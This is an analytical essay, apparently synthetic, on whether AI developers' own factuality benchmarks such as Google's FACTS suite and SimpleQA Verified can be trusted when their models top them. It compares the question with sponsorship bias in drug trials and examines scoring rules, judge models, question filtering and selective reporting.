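# Can a Factuality Benchmark Be Trusted When Its Author Leads the Leaderboard?

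## What factuality benchmarks measure and how they are built

A factuality benchmark tests how often a language model's statements are true, or at least supported by a source. It consists of a fixed set of prompts, reference answers to compare the responses with, and rules for turning that comparison into a score. Developers, the companies that build and sell the models, cite these scores when they launch a product, and some of them also write the tests. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA, and Google wrote SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS benchmarks. Each time Google published one of its tests, one of its own Gemini models led the first results table. That may mean that Gemini models get more facts right, that the tests happen to suit them, or some of both. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how such a test works, because its author makes most of the choices that affect the score.

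### What it means for a model to be factual

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that this can teach a model a lot about the world, but that it favours plausible text, which is sometimes false. Later stages of training can push a model towards accuracy, though this may make it less creative.

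Factuality benchmarks commonly judge accuracy against either facts about the world or a document that the user has supplied. A response is grounded if the document in the prompt supports every claim the response makes. A grounded response can still be false. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a company report that contains a mistake, a summary that repeats the mistake is grounded. If the summary corrects the mistake without comment, it is true but fails a grounding test, because the prompts include an instruction to rely only on the document.

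When a benchmark checks answers against facts about the world, it matters where the model gets its facts. In the simplest case, the model answers a short question from memory, without documents or a search engine. The answer has to come from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call what a model can retrieve this way its parametric knowledge. One such question in FACTS is who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

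Other tests give the model a search tool and harder questions. One question requires the sum of the birth years of three unnamed Olympic boxers. To reach the correct answer, 5821, the model must identify each man, find his birth year and add the years correctly. A wrong total can come from a poor search or bad arithmetic as easily as from a false source.

Questions about images add another way to fail, because the model must identify what is in the picture before its knowledge can help. One model was shown a photograph of a small brown butterfly of the genus *Racta*. It identified the right family but the wrong genus, *Thymelicus*, and then described the wrong continent.

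A model's score in one setting is a poor guide to its score in another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of the recall questions correctly and 73.2% of the search questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on search but 36.2% on grounding. Calling a model "more factual" therefore means little without naming the setting or a rule for combining several.

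### SimpleQA and its successors

TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019) both test recall, but by 2024 the best models did so well on them that the scores no longer separated the models. OpenAI released SimpleQA late that year as a harder replacement, with 4,326 short questions on obscure facts. It soon became the industry's standard test of recall, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025).

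Google's first entry, FACTS Grounding, tests whether a model's answers are grounded in a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it on 17 December 2024, with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in first place at 83.6%, and the paper followed in January 2025. The test has 1,719 prompts, each combining a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The average document is about 2,500 tokens long.

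In September 2025 Google returned to testing recall with SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues at Google objected that OpenAI's set contained wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics, and they cut it to 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in their results, at 55.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 52.3.

The FACTS suite came out on 9 December 2025 and covers all four settings. Its Grounding part reuses the earlier prompts with new judges. Parametric tests recall, Search tests the use of a search tool, and Multimodal tests answers to questions about images. The public portion has 3,513 examples, according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). A slightly larger portion stays private to discourage developers from training on the test.

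### From the questions to the leaderboard

A score on any of these tests depends on decisions people make about seven things: the questions, the reference answers, the model run, the judge, the scoring rule, the aggregate score and the leaderboard.

A benchmark's author decides what it asks, even when outsiders write the questions. For FACTS Grounding, third-party annotators wrote the prompts, but Google instructed them to avoid creative writing, mathematics and anything that needed expert knowledge. Google's researchers then reviewed every example and removed those that broke the rules. The recall tests also select for difficulty, by checking which questions existing models get wrong.

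Benchmark builders have to decide how exact an answer must be. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served worldwide in 2019, and the original answer is 8,282. Haas and colleagues widened it to anything between 8,199 and 8,365, which turned a response of 8,333 from wrong to right. Builders also have to catch errors in the reference answers, and checking does not catch them all. One of the sample questions that Haas and colleagues print from the cleaned-up set asks for the latitude of Lilongwe and gives the answer as 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, lies at about 14 degrees south, so a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong.

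The FACTS suite handles reference answers differently from part to part. For Parametric, a Gemini model with search drafts an answer, and three outside annotators check it and look for a Wikipedia page that supports it. For Multimodal, annotators list the facts that a good response should contain and mark some of them as essential. Grounding has no reference answers because responses are checked against the document.

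Next, someone runs the benchmark by picking the models, setting their options and collecting the responses. Small differences in settings can change the scores a great deal. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models may use tools, so the test measures memory only with the tools off. In FACTS Search, every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so that a developer with a better engine doesn't gain an advantage.

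Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions and benchmarks, runs the FACTS suite. It holds the private questions, tests the models and hosts the results. This puts only a little distance between the people who wrote the test and the people who run it, because Google owns Kaggle, and Meg Risdal, the Kaggle product lead who co-wrote *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal), is also one of the FACTS paper's many co-authors.

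Another language model, called a judge model or autorater, then grades the responses, following instructions written by the benchmark's authors. Human grading would be slow and expensive with thousands of responses per model. In the FACTS suite, the judges include Google's own Gemini models. For short answers, the judge compares the response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. FACTS Parametric adds a fourth grade for cases the judge cannot resolve. The instructions have to cover many borderline cases. For example, if a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, Google's instructions count a response as incorrect if it names Malia, Sasha and a third child, Susan. A response that offers several possible pairs of names without committing to one counts as not attempted, even if the right pair is among them.

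Benchmarks that grade long responses apply stricter rules. In FACTS Grounding, a response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. This rule alone would reward a model for saying almost nothing, so the judges also check whether the response does what the user asked. If the user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind power, a response saying only that it is clean but has some challenges counts as inaccurate, even if it is fully grounded. Multimodal likewise requires a response to cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. One model's description of a mural contained all four essential facts but failed the contradiction check because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place and gave it the wrong colour.

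### The scoring rule

Once the judge has graded every response, the scoring rule turns the grades into a number. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of questions the model declined to answer. The four usual measures are then:

- accuracy = C / (C + W + D)
- attempted accuracy = C / (C + W)
- abstention rate = D / (C + W + D)
- F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

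Accuracy treats "I don't know" and a confident mistake alike, since neither adds to C. Attempted accuracy ignores declined questions, so a model could score 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. F1 is a compromise between the two. It is their harmonic mean, which is never higher than their ordinary average. It equals 2C / (2C + 2W + D), so a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as a declined one.

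GPT-5's results on FACTS Parametric make a convenient example. Its accuracy was 55.7% and its attempted accuracy 64.3%, so

F1 = 2 × 55.7 × 64.3 / (55.7 + 64.3) = 7,163 / 120 = 59.7.

The model declined 13.3% of the questions, which the FACTS papers call the hedging rate, and answered about 31% incorrectly. Its F1 is close to the ordinary average of accuracy and attempted accuracy, 60.0, because the two figures are close to each other. They were much further apart for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that declined two questions in three. Its accuracy was 16.0% and its attempted accuracy was 49.6%, which gives an ordinary average of 32.8 and an F1 of 24.2.

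A benchmark's questions don't determine which of these measures is used as the headline score. Google ranked models by F1 on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 and by accuracy on FACTS Parametric three months later. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself with Google's grading instructions, but Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses plain accuracy as the headline score, which the group considers easier to interpret. An outsider can therefore run a benchmark and choose the scoring rule without changing the author's questions or grading instructions.

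### The FACTS Score and the launch table

A suite with several parts also needs an aggregate. Google chose the simplest one. For each part, Kaggle averages a model's accuracy on the public and private questions, and the FACTS Score is the plain average of the four results. Every part counts for a quarter, although Parametric has 2,104 questions and Multimodal only about 1,500. The launch table, from Cheng and colleagues, covered 15 models, all of them commercial. These were the top six, with figures in percent:

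| Model | Developer | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

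(The table gives GPT-5's Parametric accuracy as 55.8, while the detailed results have the 55.7 used above.)

Gemini 3 Pro's lead is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were sampled. For these six models, the 95% confidence intervals on the separate parts run from 1.6 to 3.6 points either way. If the errors on the four parts are independent, the interval on the average is a little over one point either way, and Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by seven points. The 0.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 is too small to show which is better. These intervals don't account for how the scores would change with a different judge or set of rules.

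The lead is also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro came first on Parametric and Search, but its predecessor beat it on Grounding and, by less than a point, on Multimodal. Nearly three quarters of its advantage over GPT-5 comes from Parametric. Without that part, Gemini 3 Pro would average 66.3 and GPT-5 63.8, which would cut the lead from seven points to two and a half. Gemini 3 Pro would still be first, but how large its lead looks depends a good deal on how much weight recall from memory should get. The plain average gives it a quarter.

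These are all launch scores, and Kaggle adds new models to the live leaderboard. On 26 March 2026, another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ranked first with 67.71, according to a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). But a day earlier, The Aggregate Digest listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first on the Grounding part, with 76.17.

The newsletter's numbers may be unreliable. Its leading score is lower than the 68.8 Gemini 3 Pro had at launch. The 25 March issue had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading Parametric with 78.93, but the next day's issue put it second, with 63.21, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either Kaggle rescored the model overnight or one of the issues is wrong. A Google model probably still led that spring, but the March standings don't show who leads in December 2026.

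## Three views on whether an author's own leaderboard can be believed

Readers of a launch table like the one for FACTS tend to take one of three positions. Some discount the result because Google wrote the test that its own model won. Others accept it because Google published enough detail that a rival could expose any serious flaw. A third group cares little about who wrote the test and wants to know how it works and whether outsiders get the same ranking. All three groups can agree that Google has a conflict of interest.

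### What a conflict of interest is

Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest also works well for benchmarks. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009) defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A medical researcher's primary interest might be a valid study, and the secondary one money or promotion. When a developer writes a benchmark, its primary interest is an accurate measurement and its secondary interest is selling its model.

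On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone, so Google has one over FACTS even if everyone on the project was scrupulous. The claim that the scores are biased in Google's favour needs separate evidence.

People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged on their work alone. The National Academies reply that most people who rely on the work can't judge it, and that experts may find a flaw only after it has done harm. Examining motives doesn't help much either, because research involves "many small judgments and decisions that are impractical to review", and a financial interest can sway people without their noticing.

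### The case for discounting the result

A few weeks after Gemini 3 came out, VentureBeat objected that vendors' benchmarks "are just that — vendor-provided". Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that high scores bring a developer prestige, downloads and public trust, which makes benchmarks useful for marketing and gives developers a reason to game them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites earlier scholars who called benchmarks a "technological spectacle" through which companies such as OpenAI and Google sell their technology. Branford and Kraft also argue that practices which look defensible one at a time can add up to a system that favours the richest companies, though they don't think most researchers act in bad faith.

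They rely on two cases. The first is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. The two organisations did not disclose this arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote them weren't told. The second case is Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

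Only the Llama case includes an admitted distortion. FrontierMath involved a hidden conflict of interest, but nothing in that account shows that o3's score was wrong. Neither company wrote the test in question. Branford and Kraft also concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. The cases make suspicion reasonable, but they don't show how often it would be right.

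The FACTS announcement of 9 December 2025 gives sceptics more relevant evidence. Google DeepMind introduced the suite and reported that Gemini 3 Pro had won in the same post. In the text, it highlighted the two parts where the new model had improved most on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 55% fewer errors on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. It didn't mention there that errors on Grounding had risen by about a fifth, although the table showed both models' scores. As further support, it cited Gemini's gains on SimpleQA Verified, another Google test.

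*VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a safety test for mental-health chatbots, warns that releasing a model and a test together can signal superiority over competitors, especially when the new model ranks first. It also accepts that there can be innocent reasons for doing so, such as a new model having outgrown the old tests. The warning applies only loosely to FACTS, because Gemini 3 Pro was already on sale when the benchmark launched.

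The FACTS paper shows close ties between the test's authors and Gemini. Cheng and colleagues thank the Gemini team "for the support and model access" and list eight people who sponsored the project and "provided technical guidance". Seven of the eight are among the paper's authors, all of whom are affiliated with Google or its subsidiary Kaggle. Readers can't tell what the guidance covered. Medical journals expect more detail. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, researchers should state the funder's exact role in design, conduct and analysis.

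Many of the design choices are just as hard to check. For Parametric, the researchers began with questions that interested many users and then took the least frequent topics among them. For some of the Search questions, they combined Wikipedia articles that were neither too similar nor too different. Both choices are sensible, but the paper gives no cut-off for either, and a different cut-off would have produced a different test. Such choices could help the designer's own model even if the designer didn't intend them to. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say in *Benchmarking is Broken* that designers under pressure to produce impressive results may cherry-pick examples "intentionally or not".

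### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Drug companies are in a similar position, since they pay for many of the trials that compare their products with those of rivals. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independent studies reported favourable results, we would expect about 64 in 100 sponsored ones to do so. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

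An innocent explanation may be that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, just as Google might lead its own benchmark because it has the best model. Head-to-head trials help test this explanation, because two drugs can't each be better than the other.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other, 33 of them sponsored by companies. They took 30 abstracts from the sponsored trials, masked the drugs' names and doses, and asked two physicians who didn't know the sponsors which drug had done better. The physicians agreed on all 30, and in 27 they chose the sponsor's drug.

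The clearest example comes from trials of two competing drugs, funded by the drugs' makers. All five trials that Eli Lilly funded favoured its Zyprexa (olanzapine) over Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone). Three of the four that Janssen funded favoured Risperdal, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. The relative merits of the drugs can't explain why the results differed by sponsor.

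Heres and colleagues then looked for causes. Risperidone's competitors often tested it at up to 12 mg a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that 4 to 8 mg worked best and that higher doses added side effects without extra benefit. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Other trials had debatable rules for admitting patients, or reported good results in detail and bad ones in a sentence. A letter in response, *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, describes a trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker in which the two drugs did equally well on 21 of 25 measures, but the abstract emphasized olanzapine's advantage. Heres and colleagues called most of the problems subtle, saw no attempt to mislead, and stressed that they couldn't prove any had changed a result.

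Later work casts doubt on how much trial design matters. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different funders. A drug looked 49% more effective when its maker funded the trial. But trials with different funders were similar in dose, length and the patients they enrolled, and Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had picked designs to suit their drugs. Most of the gap came from publication bias, because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well. The gap shrank after journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom could test only the features that trials recorded, so some of the problems Heres suspected may still have contributed.

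The funder's degree of control also seems to matter. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant effect of commercial funding overall. But in the studies that looked at trials where the funder could influence the work, treatment benefits were exaggerated by 12% on average (3% to 21%). This result comes from comparing subgroups, and money without control may not be harmless. Preliminary figures from a larger database, presented at the Peer Review Congress, suggest that commercial funding does exaggerate effects to a similar degree.

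### What carries over to benchmarks

A company that writes a benchmark usually controls the design, the first round of results and the announcement, which puts it closer to the trials where Nejstgaard and colleagues found exaggeration. Most of the mechanisms in medicine have a counterpart, but outsiders can correct some of them much more easily than others:

| In a drug trial | In a benchmark | Can outsiders correct it? |
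|---|---|---|
| A poor dose for the rival drug | Poor settings for a rival's model | Yes, by running the public questions with better settings |
| Rules that admit favourable patients | Filters that keep favourable questions | Partly, because the discarded questions usually stay private |
| Stress on the best outcome | A headline measure that suits the author | Yes, if the author publishes the other measures |
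| Unfavourable trials left unpublished | Unfavourable tests left unreleased | No |

FACTS contains a possible example of the dosing problem. GPT-5.1 scored 62.4% on Search, while its predecessor, GPT-5, scored 77.7%. But The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that its writers found GPT-5.1 the best model for complex searches in "Thinking" mode, which gives it more time to reason. The FACTS table doesn't give a reasoning setting for GPT-5.1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 74.5% on Search in the main table, where it is labeled "Thinking", and 69.8% in the detailed results, where it isn't. Settings may explain both gaps. A journalist's impression is weak evidence, but a rival could settle the question in an afternoon by running the 890 public Search questions.

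Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark. Nobody can rerun a drug trial this way, because the average late-stage trial costs $35 million, according to a figure Oostrom cites, and researchers can't treat the same patients again from the same starting point. Others can also publish results for new models on the same benchmark questions, so the benchmark's author can't hide later defeats as easily as a company can hide a failed trial.

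Publication bias is harder to correct, and it accounted for most of the distortion in Oostrom's data. A developer could build several tests and release only the ones its model wins, and rerunning those would not reveal the others. It could also try several versions of a model and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a related concern that entering more models in Chatbot Arena, which ranks them by users' votes, may help a developer select a better one. There is no evidence that Google withheld an unflattering factuality test, but there is also no registry of such tests to check.

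Benchmarks have a weakness that drug trials lack, because a developer can train a model on questions like those in its own benchmark.

AI has little that compares with the Zyprexa and Risperdal trials, in which two rival companies each tested the same pair of drugs. The closest is *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules software uses to decide which versions of other programs it can work with. Models from several companies proposed questions, and the researchers compared each model's accuracy on 60 questions from its own company's models with its accuracy on 120 from the others. No model did significantly better on its own company's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse (70.0% against 83.9%).

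This is evidence against the idea that a model automatically finds its own family's questions easier. It is weaker evidence about a benchmark like FACTS, where people with a commercial interest choose the questions. The samples are also small, with 60 questions on one side and 120 on the other. A gap has to reach roughly 12 points to be statistically significant, so GPT-4.1's 10-point advantage on its own side's questions was not significant. A test this size could therefore miss a bias as large as Gemini 3 Pro's seven-point lead over GPT-5 on FACTS.

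### The case for accepting the result

Good tests are expensive, and developers can afford them. Three people checked each of the 2,104 questions in FACTS Parametric and the 1,884 in FACTS Search, for a total of nearly 12,000 checks, not counting any on rejected questions. Few universities could pay for this and for running 15 commercial models. Developers also know where current models fail, which helps them write questions that are still hard.

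Medicine offers some support here too. Heres and colleagues found that company-sponsored trials often used better methods than independent ones, with careful data management and regular audits. The nine independent trials in their review had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and such trials are often too small to detect a real difference. Cochrane also found that sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that patients or researchers didn't know who got which treatment.

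Google defends FACTS mainly by publishing its methods and explaining its choices. Cheng and colleagues filtered the Parametric questions with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than with the commercial models they planned to rank, "thereby ensuring unbiased filtering". They report confidence intervals and results in which Google's newest model scores below its predecessor. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a table that ranks their models below Google's.

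Google's models don't always lead Google's own tests, either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. A rival's model leads it with 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

I would expect an author that rigged its tests to avoid losing one, but one loss is weak evidence about the tests that Google won. Openness also has limits. The published confidence intervals account for chance in the sample of questions, and they would be just as narrow if every question favoured Gemini. Rivals can rerun about half of FACTS, but Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their 544 prompts. Even when rivals can check a test, they may not have done so, and they might prefer to publish a benchmark of their own.

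### The case for judging the test, whoever wrote it

Wohnig and colleagues want evaluation to be "robust by construction rather than reliant on courtesy or goodwill". On this view, Google's motives matter much less than whether the test would give a fair result even if its author wanted to cheat. They compare benchmarks with university entrance exams, where secret questions and supervision mean that nobody has to trust the candidates.

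Their best argument is that independent authors can build unfair tests too, so distrusting only developers would miss some problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a very hard general test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, neither of which was promoting a chatbot. Wohnig and colleagues object that its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any model not used in the filtering, even one that is no better. Independence from developers can also be partial. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI has ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers.

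Supporters of this view also want results from people other than the author. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, and calls for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. VentureBeat criticized vendors' benchmarks before reporting an outside result, a blind user test that also put Gemini 3 Pro first. That test measured users' trust and preferences, not factual accuracy.

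Drug trials pose a problem for the view that a test should be judged purely by its design. Cochrane found that sponsored studies scored about as well as others on most of the usual checks for bias, yet still favoured the sponsor more often. Oostrom's work suggests that the distortion may lie in studies a company never published, which inspecting the published ones won't reveal. The author's identity therefore remains useful evidence, at least until outsiders have tested the same models on their own questions. They usually haven't done so by launch day, and a reader who waits for their results can't offer a verdict until then.

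I think the drug evidence justifies some discount on a developer's launch results, but it can't say how many points to take off. How large the discount should be, and when outside checks can remove it, depends on questions of fact:

- Do authors lead their own benchmarks more often than their models lead comparable tests by others?
- Do the author's filters leave questions that suit its own model?
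- Would another reasonable scoring rule put a different model first?
- Do judge models grade responses from their own maker too generously?
- Do the author's models lose their advantage on fresh questions of the same kind?
- Do outsiders get the same ranking when they choose the questions and run the models themselves?
- Do models with higher scores make fewer false statements to the people who use them?

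## How often authors lead their own leaderboards, and what that shows

At launch, the author's own model came first on all four of the best-known factuality benchmarks from OpenAI and Google. But four is a small sample, and people ask about these benchmarks partly because their authors won. A fairer count includes other tests that the two companies wrote.

The last four tests in this table are included for comparison and don't strictly measure factuality. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure information on the web, HealthBench grades their answers in health conversations, and GDPval compares their work with that of professionals. Humanity's First Exam checks whether they get easy questions right every time. A dash means the current leader is uncertain.

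| Test | Author | Launch | First at launch | Did the author lead? | Latest leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | October 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Yes | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by DeepSeek's own figure |
| FACTS Grounding | Google | December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental (Google) | Yes | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), March 2026 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Google | September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Yes | – |
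| FACTS suite | Google | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google), March 2026 |
| BrowseComp | OpenAI | April 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | Yes, but with no rivals | – |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Yes | – |
| GDPval | OpenAI | September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | No | – |
| Humanity's First Exam | Google | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | No | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), November 2026 |

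Authors led their own leaderboards on six of the eight tests. BrowseComp hardly counts, because OpenAI's launch results covered only its own models, although it published the code in *simple-evals* so that anyone can test others. SimpleQA had limited competition too. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* compared four of the company's own models, and the accompanying paper added several from Anthropic.

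It is less certain who leads now than who led at launch. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first on SimpleQA with 97.1%, while the 44 listed models average 37.8%. All 44 scores come from the models' developers. DeepSeek's model probably had a search tool, since Haas and colleagues saw nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified once models could use tools. If so, DeepSeek didn't beat OpenAI at recalling facts from memory.

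The leader on FACTS Grounding depends on the version. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Gemini models in the top three places, with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview first at 87.8%. The table uses the newer version in the FACTS suite, where The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 first.

### When the author's model lost

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts that should be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

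Each of the 136 prompt families has a starting prompt and three variations that change details such as the wording or layout but keep the same logic. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model attempts each prompt four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on 92.4% of the families, the best of 18 models. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, according to Rojas. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal calls Google's flagship, scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%. The gaps were much smaller on single attempts, where Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly and Neon 96.8%. People averaged 90.8% on one attempt at the starting prompts.

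Astra's 12-point lead over Carbon is probably too large to be luck. By a rough calculation, chance in which 136 families were selected could explain a gap of only about eight points.

Google chose to make this result public when Kelly (2026) announced the exam on the company's blog, in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The hackathon offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

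Still, the exam reveals little about Google's factuality tests, because 73% of the models' errors came from misreading images, for instance by miscounting objects.

When an author loses on its own test, that also doesn't prove the test is fair, since a design can work against its author. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the five were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this filter may have made the test harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

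OpenAI has also published a benchmark, GDPval, on which a competitor's model led at launch. Expert graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as a professional's on just under half of the tasks, compared with about four in ten for GPT-5, which came second.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also outscored several OpenAI models on OpenAI's own SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both SimpleQA Verified and OpenAI's full set of questions. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 55.1, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5 and 50.0 for o3.

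But the 13 didn't include GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the model answered 62.5% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, which gives an F1 of about 62.6. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 from its developer interface two months before Google's paper came out, which may explain why Google left it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore beat the OpenAI models Google tested, but not OpenAI's best reported score.

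The same results provide a small check on Google's editing of the questions. With the same judge for both sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 4.6 points on OpenAI's full set and by 3.3 points on Google's selection from it, so the selection didn't create the lead.

### Why an author's model might lead

The simplest explanation for an author's lead is that the author has the best model. OpenAI and Google build some of the strongest models, so they often win tests that other people write. For example, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google's model came first on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test written by Artificial Analysis. Developers may also write tests for abilities they have worked hard to improve, so their models could lead even if the test is unbiased.

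Another possibility is that the test is tilted, meaning that its design puts the author's model higher than an equally careful outsider's test would. Researchers may tilt a test unintentionally if they refine its questions and grading rules while looking mostly at their own model's answers.

Launch results alone often can't show whether a benchmark favours its author's models or those models are better. On FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues reported Gemini models in the first three places, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth at 79.4%. A test that favoured Google's way of training models would raise the scores of the whole Gemini family, but so would a real strength at basing answers on the documents provided.

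Finally, the public may see more of an author's wins than its losses. A developer can abandon a test that its model loses, or publish the test and later stop reporting the scores. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly, since OpenAI may not have run the test or may have thought it out of date.

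The same announcement highlighted Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles that come without instructions. That score came from a setup that let Astra carry its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also recorded 62.7% with its standard setup. Both scores are real, and readers can find the lower one because the foundation published it. When a developer runs its own test, there may be nobody else to publish the lower score.

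Developers also choose when to launch a benchmark. FACTS Grounding came out six days after the Gemini model that topped it, and the FACTS suite came out three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days after the FACTS suite, too late for the launch table, and by March 2026 GPT-5.2 was leading the Grounding part. Google may not have planned this, but a developer that publishes a benchmark soon after releasing a new model has a better chance of coming first.

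### How much one win or loss should count

An author's lead on its own leaderboard is evidence that the benchmark favors the author only if authors lead such benchmarks more often than fair ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often they do.

Suppose developers have built 200 tests, half of them fair and half biased toward their own models. Their models lead on 40% of the fair tests and 80% of the biased ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

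| | Author leads | Author doesn't lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair tests | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Tilted tests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All tests | 120 | 80 | 200 |

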